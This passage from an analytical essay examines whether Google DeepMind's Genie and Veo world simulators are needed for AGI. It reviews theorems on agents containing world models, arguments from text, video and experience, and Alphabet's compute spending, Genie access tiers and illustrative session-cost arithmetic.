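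The theorem also implies that an agent competent at many goals in a world generated by Genie must have learned how that world behaves, including its errors. If cups in the simulation sometimes pass through tables, the agent's model will include that.

### How later work has changed the result

Real agents often act partly at random and see only part of their surroundings. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases if δ is below one half. Randomness makes it harder to infer an agent's world model from its choices, because the agent can divide them between options. For 100 pulls of the drawer with a δ of 0.1, the bound on the error rises from 4.8 points to about 7.4. Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for an agent that doesn't act at random. These goals offer a choice between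 only two sequences, such as the drawer opening on every pull or staying shut on every pull.

The extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals concern the true state of the world. The agent can raise the correct arm, wander at random and eventually succeed without ever finding out that it has. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals concern only what the agent can observe, and that it might also fail if slow success counted for less than quick success. The second case is an important gap because most useful jobs have deadlines.

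*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes a limit on the agent's average loss instead of competence at every goal. In the bet at k = 3, the left arm wins 65 percent of the time and the right arm 35 percent. An agent that chooses the wrong arm a fifth of the time wins 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35, or 59 percent, which is about 9 percent less than the best possible 65 percent. An agent with a small average loss therefore can't often be wrong about bets with a clear favourite, though it can be wrong more often about close ones.

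Nayebi's result also covers memory. Suppose a robot has put a cup in one of two identical cupboards and closed both doors. The scene now looks the same whichever cupboard holds the cup, so a robot that bets well on where the cup is must remember which one it chose. This memory is the agent's counterpart to object permanence, which Genie's worlds still lack over longer periods.

Such proofs have limits. Nayebi notes that no theorem can show that an agent must track differences its goals never test. An agent that works only with spreadsheets has no reason to model drawers. Even a perfect model of an action's usual effects doesn't settle what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. If the drawer opens on 30 percent of pulls and stayed shut this time, the model doesn't show whether a push would have moved it.

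Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the most direct criticism in *World Models in Pieces*. They prove that an imperfect agent that acts only on its goal and the current state will exceed any fixed failure rate once goals are deep enough. For example, an agent that does 99 percent as well as the best possible agent on each sub-goal, independently, does only 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13 percent, as well over 200 sub-goals. The original theorem remains true for a given depth, but agents capable enough to guarantee the very accurate models in the bottom row of the table may not exist.

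Lu and colleagues instead test an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. An agent booking a trip online may need to log in correctly, but it can be wrong about what the help button does and still book the trip. For 100 attempts with p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, they guarantee that the agent's estimate for the tested transition is accurate to within about 3 points. They require competence only on goals that isolate that transition. A practical drawback is that the tester has to supply the true probability to certify the agent's estimate.

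Richens also co-authored *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model as a partial world model to guide a simulated robot arm at a table. The language model first narrowed the options to actions likely to work, such as picking up a block with nothing on top of it, and then predicted the results of only those actions. The arm earned higher rewards this way than with a full world model. A language model can therefore serve as a useful world model for arranging blocks. But the researchers gave the arm ready-made skills for grasping and placing, so the language model did not have to work out how to move the gripper.

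### Does video hold knowledge that text lacks?

Hassabis and Vinyals have both suggested that text leaves out much of what an AI needs to know about the physical world. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that language models lack a grounded understanding of the physical world because they work mainly with pieces of text. The paper connects this to Moravec's paradox, the observation that chess and language are easier for machines than the movements any toddler can make.

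Text contains plenty of physics, and Zhu points out that it is full of events, actions and consequences. A language model can learn from text that wet floors are slippery. It is much less likely to learn how a particular mop bends, because hardly anyone writes that down, though video shows it thousands of times.

Video also supplies much more data per example. Zhu notes that a robot arm's action may consist of seven numbers, while a single picture can contain millions. This comparison overstates the advantage because most of the picture's numbers are irrelevant to the task, but a network that predicts the whole picture still has far more to learn from than one that predicts only the action.

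A model trained on video can learn that a jar opens without learning which movements would open it. Researchers can train a second network to infer the action between two frames. But Zhu warns that several actions may look the same, and that a robot may be unable to carry out what the video predicts.

The SIMA 2 results suggest that training on images and video isn't enough for a model to act well, since Gemini already had that training and still needed game training. But the earlier training may have helped, because the same game training might have worked less well on a text-only model.

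To test this fairly, researchers would train two models on the same text with the same computing power, and give one of them video as well. They would then teach both models the same robot tasks and compare how much practice each one needed. They would also test both on written problems in engineering or medicine, to see whether knowledge from video helps with desk work. Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have published such a comparison for Gemini. Without it, the argument from missing knowledge is plausible for physical skill and mostly untested for everything else.

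### Do agents need an unlimited supply of environments?

The lab's other practical argument is that agents run out of environments to train in. The theorem gives this argument little support, since an agent can show it has a world model by succeeding at many goals in one environment. Variety matters in practice because an agent trained in one kitchen may learn that plates are always on the left, and only training in other kitchens will correct this.

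A thousand training environments help only if they differ in ways that matter and behave consistently. Wang and colleagues surveyed 200 papers on world models and found that 125 made controllability a main contribution, 46 diversity and only 34 physics. These figures show that physics has received much less attention than control, though they don't measure success at either. The survey also lists as a fault that the same action can have different visible effects at different times. When that happens, an agent in training can't learn a stable rule about how, for example, drawers behave.

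Environments are scarcer for some kinds of work than for others. Mathematics needs very few, because a proof checker can judge attempts at any number of problems, and a programmer's tests do something similar for code. Web tasks are harder to practise, because an agent can't buy tickets a million times on a real airline's site. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a language model that simulates digital environments by predicting what they would return after each action. This gives developers more scale and control than the real environments do. Its developers call world modelling a crucial missing piece for general agents. DeepMind's scarcity argument therefore also applies to digital work, where the simulator can produce text instead of video.

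Generated video could help most with training for physical tasks, because real practice is slow and expensive. But fleets of real robots or better conventional simulators could also provide varied practice, and generated video would have to be cheaper and more accurate than these alternatives.

### The objection from language models

The obvious objection to the lab's case is that AI has advanced so far without generated worlds. In 2026, language models trained with reinforcement learning proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they now do much of the programming at the companies that build them. None of this work needs a video simulator, because proofs can be checked against the rules of logic and programs against their tests.

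This is strong evidence about two of the most demanding kinds of intellectual work, but weaker evidence that text alone is enough, because many leading models also learn from images.

It also does not show that these models lack a world model. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, researchers still disagree about whether they have one, and the evidence is mixed. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) describes the knowledge in current language-model agents as fragmented across the network, the prompt, stored documents and surrounding software, which makes it hard to inspect or correct. If such an agent became reliable enough at long tasks, the theorem would imply that it had learned how its digital environment responds, provided the theorem's assumptions about states and goals held.

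Some agents already use that knowledge to plan. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* discusses one such system, SimuRA, which tries out candidate actions in a world model based on a language model before it acts. A plan for editing a database can be a sequence of sentences, and a picture seems unlikely to add anything.

Supporters of generative simulation can reply that mathematics and software are the easiest cases, because their environments are already digital and their results are easy to check. Hassabis made a related point at Cannes, saying that a full AGI has to understand the physical world. The reply is sound for robots, but supporters who make it concede most of the objection for digital work.

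### The objection from real experience

David Silver, who led AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who wrote the "bitter lesson" essay, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI systems which imitate people will run short of useful new material and struggle to go beyond what people know. They propose that agents learn mainly from the results of their own actions, over months or years, with rewards that come from the environment. A fitness assistant, for example, could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep instead of from a rater's opinion of its advice.

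One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for mathematics. It started with about 100,000 human proofs and produced roughly 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. The checker never drifts or produces a false result, as a learned simulator may.

On this view, the basic weakness of a simulator trained on internet video is that an agent inside it can't discover anything that the footage and the model's generalisations don't support. A robot that tries a new grip on a jar in a generated kitchen sees only the model's prediction of the result, so it would have to try the grip on a real jar to find out whether it works.

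Supporters of simulation can answer that real experience is slow and sometimes dangerous. They can also point to the *WEVO* and *WorldSample* robot experiments, where adding a learned world model gave better results than real practice alone. Both experiments fitted the model to recordings of the robot itself, so it extended real experience rather than replacing it.

Silver and Sutton do not dispute that. They suggest that agents could plan with a world model that predicts the consequences of their actions, and Silver helped build MuZero, which plans this way. Richens and colleagues also come close to their position. They write that when a good enough model can't be learned in advance, some learning during the task will be necessary, and the speed of interaction with the environment will limit it. The remaining dispute is about how much a robot can learn from other people's videos.

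### Why predict pixels at all?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, agrees with Google DeepMind that AI needs world models but thinks they should not generate pictures. Zidan and colleagues describe the design he proposed in 2022, in which a world model uses abstract representations to fill in missing information about the present and predict the results of imagined actions.

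If a camera films the rolling ball from the first section while a tree moves in the wind outside the window, a model that generates pixels has to predict the tree as well as the ball. If the ball covers 1 percent of the picture and the leaves cover 30 percent, a training score that counts every pixel equally gives the leaves 30 times as much weight as the ball. Nobody can predict how each leaf will move, and the ball's path doesn't depend on the leaves.

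LeCun's approach, called a joint-embedding predictive architecture or JEPA, turns each picture into a list of numbers z. It trains a predictor f to make this difference small:

‖ f(zₜ, aₜ) − zₜ₊₁ ‖²

The model can omit the leaves from z and keep the ball's position and speed. Like other compact models, it could also produce the same useless list for every picture. Zhu describes a recent remedy, LeWorldModel, which prevents this by pushing the lists for different pictures to spread out in a bell-shaped pattern.

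The argument for discarding details is strongest when an agent uses the model for its own planning. It is weaker when a person or a separate agent has to see the model's output, as the robot policies did in the Veo simulator. Supporters of generation can also point out that the discarded details sometimes matter, since a model that ignores leaves would work badly for a gardening robot.

The two approaches may also be closer than they seem. Zhu reports on Fast-WAM, a model that learns to predict video and choose actions together. It can act without generating video and still performs about as well as systems that generate both. Predicting pixels seems to have helped during training but not to have been needed afterwards. This supports Vinyals's hope of learning from video, but weakens the idea that a robot should plan by generating pictures.

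The comparison has much less evidence on LeCun's side. Of the 163 systems that Wang and colleagues examined, 63 were diffusion models and only 5 used LeCun's approach. They focused on models that could serve as simulators, so their survey probably undercounts research on abstract prediction.

According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, LeCun also holds that language models that write one token at a time lack world models in principle. This is hard to reconcile with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which applies to any design. If a language-model agent met their standard of competence, it would contain a world model. LeCun can still maintain that no language-model agent will ever meet that standard, a prediction about how capable these models can become that the theorem doesn't settle.

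### How much depends on the definition of AGI?

There is a good case that digital work requires a world model, but little case that it requires a video generator. An agent that runs a company's accounts for a month has to anticipate what its software and colleagues will do, and the theorem gives some reason to think it can't succeed without learning to predict this. But the model it needs is about files, messages and rules. If the agent has too few real tasks to practise on, a simulator that generates text or web pages will usually be more useful than one that generates physical scenes such as kitchens.

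Physical work is different because AI systems lack both the knowledge it requires and enough opportunities to practise. Nobody has shown that generated video is the only way to provide either, and the evidence so far favours simulators fitted to a particular robot. Still, a lab that wants general-purpose robots has good reason to invest in models like Genie and Veo.

The answer depends on whether AGI must include physical skill. If AGI means the ability to do the full range of intellectual tasks, as it does here, an AI could qualify without being able to load a dishwasher. It would still need some physical understanding, because engineers, surgeons and detectives constantly reason about objects. It could show that understanding by explaining from a video why a machine keeps jamming. To do this, it would need to process video, and perhaps be trained on it, but it wouldn't need to generate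 an environment that someone can walk around in.

If AGI must also perform manual tasks, world simulation becomes much more important, though it is still only one possible route. It could even come after AGI in the narrower sense, the reverse of the order the lab expects. An AI that had mastered research and programming might help build the accurate simulators that robots need, which would then be a step toward AGI in the broader sense.

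## How much computing power, money and product effort has gone into world simulation?

Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports its spending on data centres and chips only for the company as a whole, and its executives describe how they divide computing power among broad groups such as Cloud and Search. Neither source includes figures for Genie, Veo or Omni, so outsiders have to judge the company's commitment mostly from who may use the models, for how long and at what price.

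### What Alphabet spends

Alphabet's capital spending came to $91.4 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026). The vast majority went to technical infrastructure, with about 60 percent of that spent on servers and the rest on data centres and networking equipment.

Spending in 2026 will be more than double that. In February Alphabet forecast $175 billion to $185 billion, and by July it had raised the range to $195 billion to $205 billion. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports spending of $51.4 billion in the third quarter, up from $24.0 billion a year earlier. That was 40 percent of the quarter's revenue and $9.1 billion more than the company's operations brought in. Alphabet sold shares and borrowed to cover the gap. To meet its plan, it would have to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion by the end of December.

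Alphabet's total capital spending is too large to show how much goes to world simulation. A program costing $1 billion a year would be about half a percent of the 2026 figure, and Alphabet's forecast has a margin of $10 billion. Capital spending also excludes researchers' salaries and the electricity that the chips use.

Google DeepMind has disclosed more about the resources behind some of its world simulation work than others. The published figures for UniSim, the 2023 simulator, come to about 246,000 chip-hours of training. On the Genie 4 page, Hadsell and colleagues describe the model's abilities and limits but give no training cost, number of chips or budget.

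### How executives divide the computing power

In February, Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said she expected just over half of the company's machine learning computing power in 2026 to go to Cloud, the business that rents computers and AI models to other companies. The remainder has to cover Google DeepMind's research, Search, YouTube, the Gemini app and the rest of Alphabet.

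Even this division is imprecise, because much of Cloud's share also runs Gemini. Sundar Pichai said in July that the chips serving most Cloud customers mainly run Google's own models, according to the transcript *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*.

Pichai also said that when Google allocates TPUs, the AI chips it designs itself, it first sets aside what it needs "to compete at the frontier in terms of AGI development". Search, YouTube and Cloud come next.

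That order would favour Genie if Alphabet counts it as AGI development, as the lab's "stepping stone" statements suggest it should. But Pichai named only Gemini 4, which was then in training and, he said, receiving "a lot of our compute and effort". His prepared remarks that day covered Omni and Antigravity, Google's platform for building software with agents, but not Genie. He may have left Genie out only because the lab hadn't yet announced Genie 4.

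Genie came up on the February call, a week after Project Genie opened to subscribers, when a Morgan Stanley analyst asked how it might fit into YouTube. Pichai said that he had spent a lot of time creating worlds with it, that it would have wide uses, and that it was a further step in building world models. He then talked about giving such tools to YouTube's creators. On the same call, Ashkenazi said the company estimates the potential near-term and long-term returns of each proposed investment before it allocates money. A tool for video creators is easy to justify in that process, but simulated worlds for training robots could take many years to earn anything, so their advocates have to rely on the long-term estimate.

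### A shortage of chips

Pichai told investors in February that he expected to be short of computing capacity all year, and that capacity was what worried him most. The shortage continued in July, and Ashkenazi said Google would rent more capacity from other companies until it had built enough of its own, even though this would reduce Cloud's profit margin.

Meanwhile, demand from developers and companies using Google's models through its programming interface rose from more than 10 billion tokens processed per minute at the start of the year to about 22 billion by July. Pichai (2026) reported in the *Q2 2026 earnings call* that Cloud revenue had risen 82 percent in a year.

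Google also sells TPU systems to outside buyers, and Rijo notes that these sales contributed meaningfully to Cloud's growth in the third quarter. Google could therefore nearly always earn money elsewhere from the chips that run Genie worlds. Its infrastructure customers include World Labs, which works on spatial intelligence, and David Silver's start-up, Ineffable Intelligence, so Google supplies computing power to some of its own researchers' competitors.

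These statements show that Alphabet rations computing power between its businesses. They don't show how Google DeepMind divides its own share, or whether Genie's researchers have had to wait for chips. Google has responded publicly to doubts about its position in general terms. In a note to staff during the August reorganisation, Pichai said that Google had the talent, computing power and distribution to compete, Nolan reported.

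### Who has been allowed to use Genie?

Genie 3 began as a closed preview in August 2025, and Google opened Project Genie to the public on 29 January 2026. *I built marshmallow castles in Google's new AI world generator* (Bellan, 2026) describes the launch as part of a wider push to gather user feedback.

Few people could use Project Genie. Users had to be at least 18, live in the United States and pay $250 a month for Google's AI Ultra plan, according to Engadget's *Google's Project Genie lets you create your own 3D interactive worlds*. Each world lasted 60 seconds. Particle.news' *Google DeepMind Rolls Out Project Genie to AI Ultra Subscribers*, a summary of press coverage, says the lab linked this limit to the cost of generating worlds in real time and to the hardware it dedicates to each session.

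Access then widened in stages.

| Date | Model | Who could use it | Longest session |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Genie 3 | A small group of academics and creators | A few minutes, according to the lab |
| 29 January 2026 | Genie 3 | US subscribers to AI Ultra, at $250 a month | 60 seconds |
| 19 May 2026 | Genie 3 | Ultra subscribers worldwide, at $200 a month, in a gradual rollout | 60 seconds |
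| 27 October 2026 | Genie 4 | Trusted testers | A few minutes, according to the lab |
| 18 November 2026 | Genie 4 and an upgraded Genie 3 | Eligible Ultra subscribers, with a waitlist for the AI Pro plan | 3 minutes for Genie 3 |

*Simulate real-world places with Project Genie and Street View* (Rivas, Herbert and Segaran, 2026), the May announcement, introduced a feature that starts a world from Google's street-level photographs of a real place in the United States. The announcement still called Project Genie an "experimental research prototype". The service is available wherever Google sells the Ultra plan, according to Google's help page *Get started with Project Genie*.

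When the lab introduced Genie 4 in October, it promised to open the model to Ultra subscribers and to early partners who build software with Google's models. Subscribers got it 22 days later, whereas the public had waited almost six months after the announcement of Genie 3. Rivas and Kumar (2026) announced the subscriber release in *Genie 4 is now available*, and らぼまる's *Genie 4、Google AI Ultra対象ユーザーに提供開始* (2026) quotes the details, including a gallery of worlds made by other users and an agent that helps people design their own.

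*Google DeepMind releases Genie 4 world model to AI Ultra subscribers* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that the session limit for Genie 3 has tripled. Either the model has become cheaper to run or Google has decided to spend more on each user. Press reports before the November launch put Genie 4's limit at two minutes. If that still applies, subscribers get longer sessions with Genie 3 than with Genie 4, which would make sense if Genie 4 costs more per minute.

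The product work involves several parts of Google. People from Google DeepMind, Google Maps and Google Labs, the company's home for experimental products, signed the May announcement. The lab has connected its model to Street View and built a gallery, which strongly suggests that it is interested in a product. But after ten months Project Genie is still available only on Google's most expensive consumer plan, and according to overfeed.news, the lab says both models remain in "the frontier research space".

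### An illustration: what could a million sessions a day cost?

The 60-second limit suggests that an interactive world is expensive to run. The expense comes from the deadline for each frame. A chatbot can handle many people's requests together on the same chips because nobody minds if a word arrives a tenth of a second late, but Genie 3 can't tolerate that delay. If each session has its own hardware, as Particle.news reports, those chips are occupied even while the user stands still.

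Google has not said how many chips a session needs. The following figures are an illustration, not an estimate of Google's costs. They assume that renting one chip costs $3 an hour, a round number chosen for easy arithmetic and not taken from Google's price list. The cost of a session is then

cost = chips × minutes × $3 / 60

A million one-minute sessions a day, spread evenly, would mean about 694 people playing at any moment, because a day has 1,440 minutes.

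| Chips per session | Cost of one minute | Cost of a million one-minute sessions | Cost of a year at a million a day | Chips in use on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.05 | $50,000 | $18 million | 694 |
| 4 | $0.20 | $200,000 | $73 million | 2,778 |
| 16 | $0.80 | $800,000 | $292 million | 11,111 |

The results are proportional to the price, so a reader who thinks $1.50 is more realistic can halve them. Google would pay less than a rental price for its own chips. But people don't play evenly throughout the day. If the busiest hour had three times the average number of players, the scenario in the bottom row would need about 33,000 chips, and many of them would sit idle at night unless Google used them for other work.

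A session might need only one chip. GameNGen, the neural version of DOOM, ran on one, though its pictures were much simpler. A session could also need more than 16, because Genie 4 relies on a Gemini model to plan events during the session, and the illustration leaves that out.

On these assumptions, Alphabet could easily pay for a million sessions a day. Google advertises a network that lets a Cloud customer join a million AI chips into one supercomputer, and even the scenario in the most expensive row of the table would use only about 1 percent of that many. Much wider use would be harder to pay for. The Gemini app had 950 million monthly users in July. If 1 percent of them played for one minute a day, the cost would be between $475,000 and $7.6 million a day, or up to about $2.8 billion a year, and most of them would be playing for free.

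The same arithmetic helps explain the choice of plan. At 16 chips per session, a subscriber who pays $200 a month would use up the fee in about 4.2 hours of play, compared with about 67 hours at one chip. A plan at a tenth of the price would cover only 25 minutes a month at 16 chips. A short time limit and a high price both keep the company's potential losses small while it learns how much people want to play.

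Running the model for users could also cost more than training it. At $3 an hour, UniSim's training would cost about $740,000, less than one day's cost in the illustration's bottom row. Genie 3 and 4 surely needed far more training than UniSim, so the comparison only shows how quickly the cost of running a popular simulator would build up.

Training agents in Genie 3 would cost less than offering it to the public. The third Dreamer agent practised for 100 million steps to find diamonds in Minecraft. At one step per frame and Genie 3's 24 frames a second, that much practice would take about 1,160 hours and cost roughly $3,500 with one chip per session, or $56,000 with 16. A hundred copies of the agent running at once would finish in about half a day. Training a general agent would take many such runs, and a second model would have to score the attempts, but a thousand runs would still cost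 $3.5 million to $56 million. Unless a session needs far more than 16 chips, cost alone doesn't explain why Google DeepMind's only published experiment on training an agent in Genie 3 was preliminary.

### How does this compare with the effort on Gemini?

Google releases Gemini models much more often than Genie models. In the almost 15 months between Genie 3 and Genie 4, it released Gemini 3, 3.5 Flash, 3.6 Flash, 3.8 Flash and the first Gemini 4 model, along with several smaller or more specialised versions. Pichai said in July that releasing models almost every month was part of the plan. Counting releases exaggerates the difference, since a new version of Flash may be a modest update while each Genie has been a large step. Still, frequent updates need testing, hardware and support staff on a scale that Genie has not needed.

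The gap in users is wider. The Gemini app has 950 million monthly users, and nearly 90 percent of the Fortune 100 use Gemini Enterprise, the version for businesses. Project Genie can't have more users than AI Ultra has subscribers. In February Alphabet reported more than 325 million paid subscriptions across its consumer services but gave no separate number for Ultra.

On November 18, Genie 4 reached Ultra subscribers, while Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released the same day, was open to any software developer at $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million tokens written. A minute of play costs 80 cents in the illustration's bottom row. The same money would buy about 53,000 tokens of Gemini's writing, roughly the length of a short novel, so Google would have to value the minute of play quite highly to prefer it.

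Coding has been a more urgent concern for Google than world simulation. Asked in July whether Google could keep up with its rivals, Pichai acknowledged that its models needed to improve at writing software, including as agents, and said the teams were "very, very focused on it". He added that Google would need a larger base model, Gemini 4, to compete at the frontier. The lab's head also stressed agents in the September interview that Montti covered. Pichai's answer shows that the company felt it was behind in coding, and a company short of chips has an obvious reason to send them there first, though this doesn't prove that anyone took people or chips away from Genie.

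The comparison is less clear if Omni counts as world simulation, because part of the program then already has Gemini's audience and something like its pace of releases. Omni is available in the Gemini app, where the number of people creating videos each day rose 40 percent in the two months after Omni's launch. Omni had reached version 1.2 by early November.

### A side project, or a cost inside Gemini?

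The evidence supports two accounts of Google's spending on world simulation. In one, it is a small project beside Gemini, with a limited group of users and long gaps between versions, and executives don't include it when they publicly list their priorities for chips. In the other, Google spends heavily on it, but the money appears under Gemini. Genie 4 depends on Omni, which Kavukcuoglu considers a world model in its own right. Pichai said that a lot of computing power was going to Gemini 4, and some of that may have gone to learning from video.

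There is no single correct way to divide the cost of shared training between projects. In an invented example, training a Gemini model costs 100 units with video and 80 without, and turning the result into Genie costs another 5. World simulation then costs 5 units if the lab would have trained on video anyway, and 25 if it added the video for simulation. The video also helps Gemini answer questions about users' photographs and recordings, so charging all 20 units to world simulation would be unfair. Google's own accountants would have as much trouble choosing between these figures as an outsider would.

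If Genie is a side project, it should suffer whenever Gemini is in difficulty. New versions should continue to arrive more than a year apart, and access should stay narrow even as Google installs more chips. If Genie instead draws on work already paid for under Gemini, a better Omni or Gemini should lead to a better Genie within months and at little extra cost, so pressure to improve Gemini could help Genie.

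In the summer of 2026, Gemini 3.5 Pro was late, Gemini 4 was in training and computing power was scarce. Yet Genie 4 came out that October, five months after Omni, with a much longer list of contributors than Genie 3. This fits the shared-cost account better, but it isn't decisive. The lab may have committed the people and chips before these problems began, and the timing of the two releases could be a coincidence.

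Google has, however, kept use of its simulated worlds small through price, time limits and waitlists, and each world runs on chips that could be serving Gemini's customers. Spending on training the models may therefore need to be considered separately from spending on running them. Google has probably spent a good deal on teaching its models from video, mostly to benefit Gemini, and much less on letting people or agents act in the resulting worlds.

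Google could narrow the uncertainty without publishing a budget by saying how it trained Genie 4. If Genie 4 started from Omni's trained network, most of the money went into Omni, and Genie was a fairly cheap addition. If the lab trained Genie 4 separately, on the scale its 2025 job advertisement described, the program itself was expensive. Google could also say how many hours a day Genie runs for training agents and how many for subscribers.
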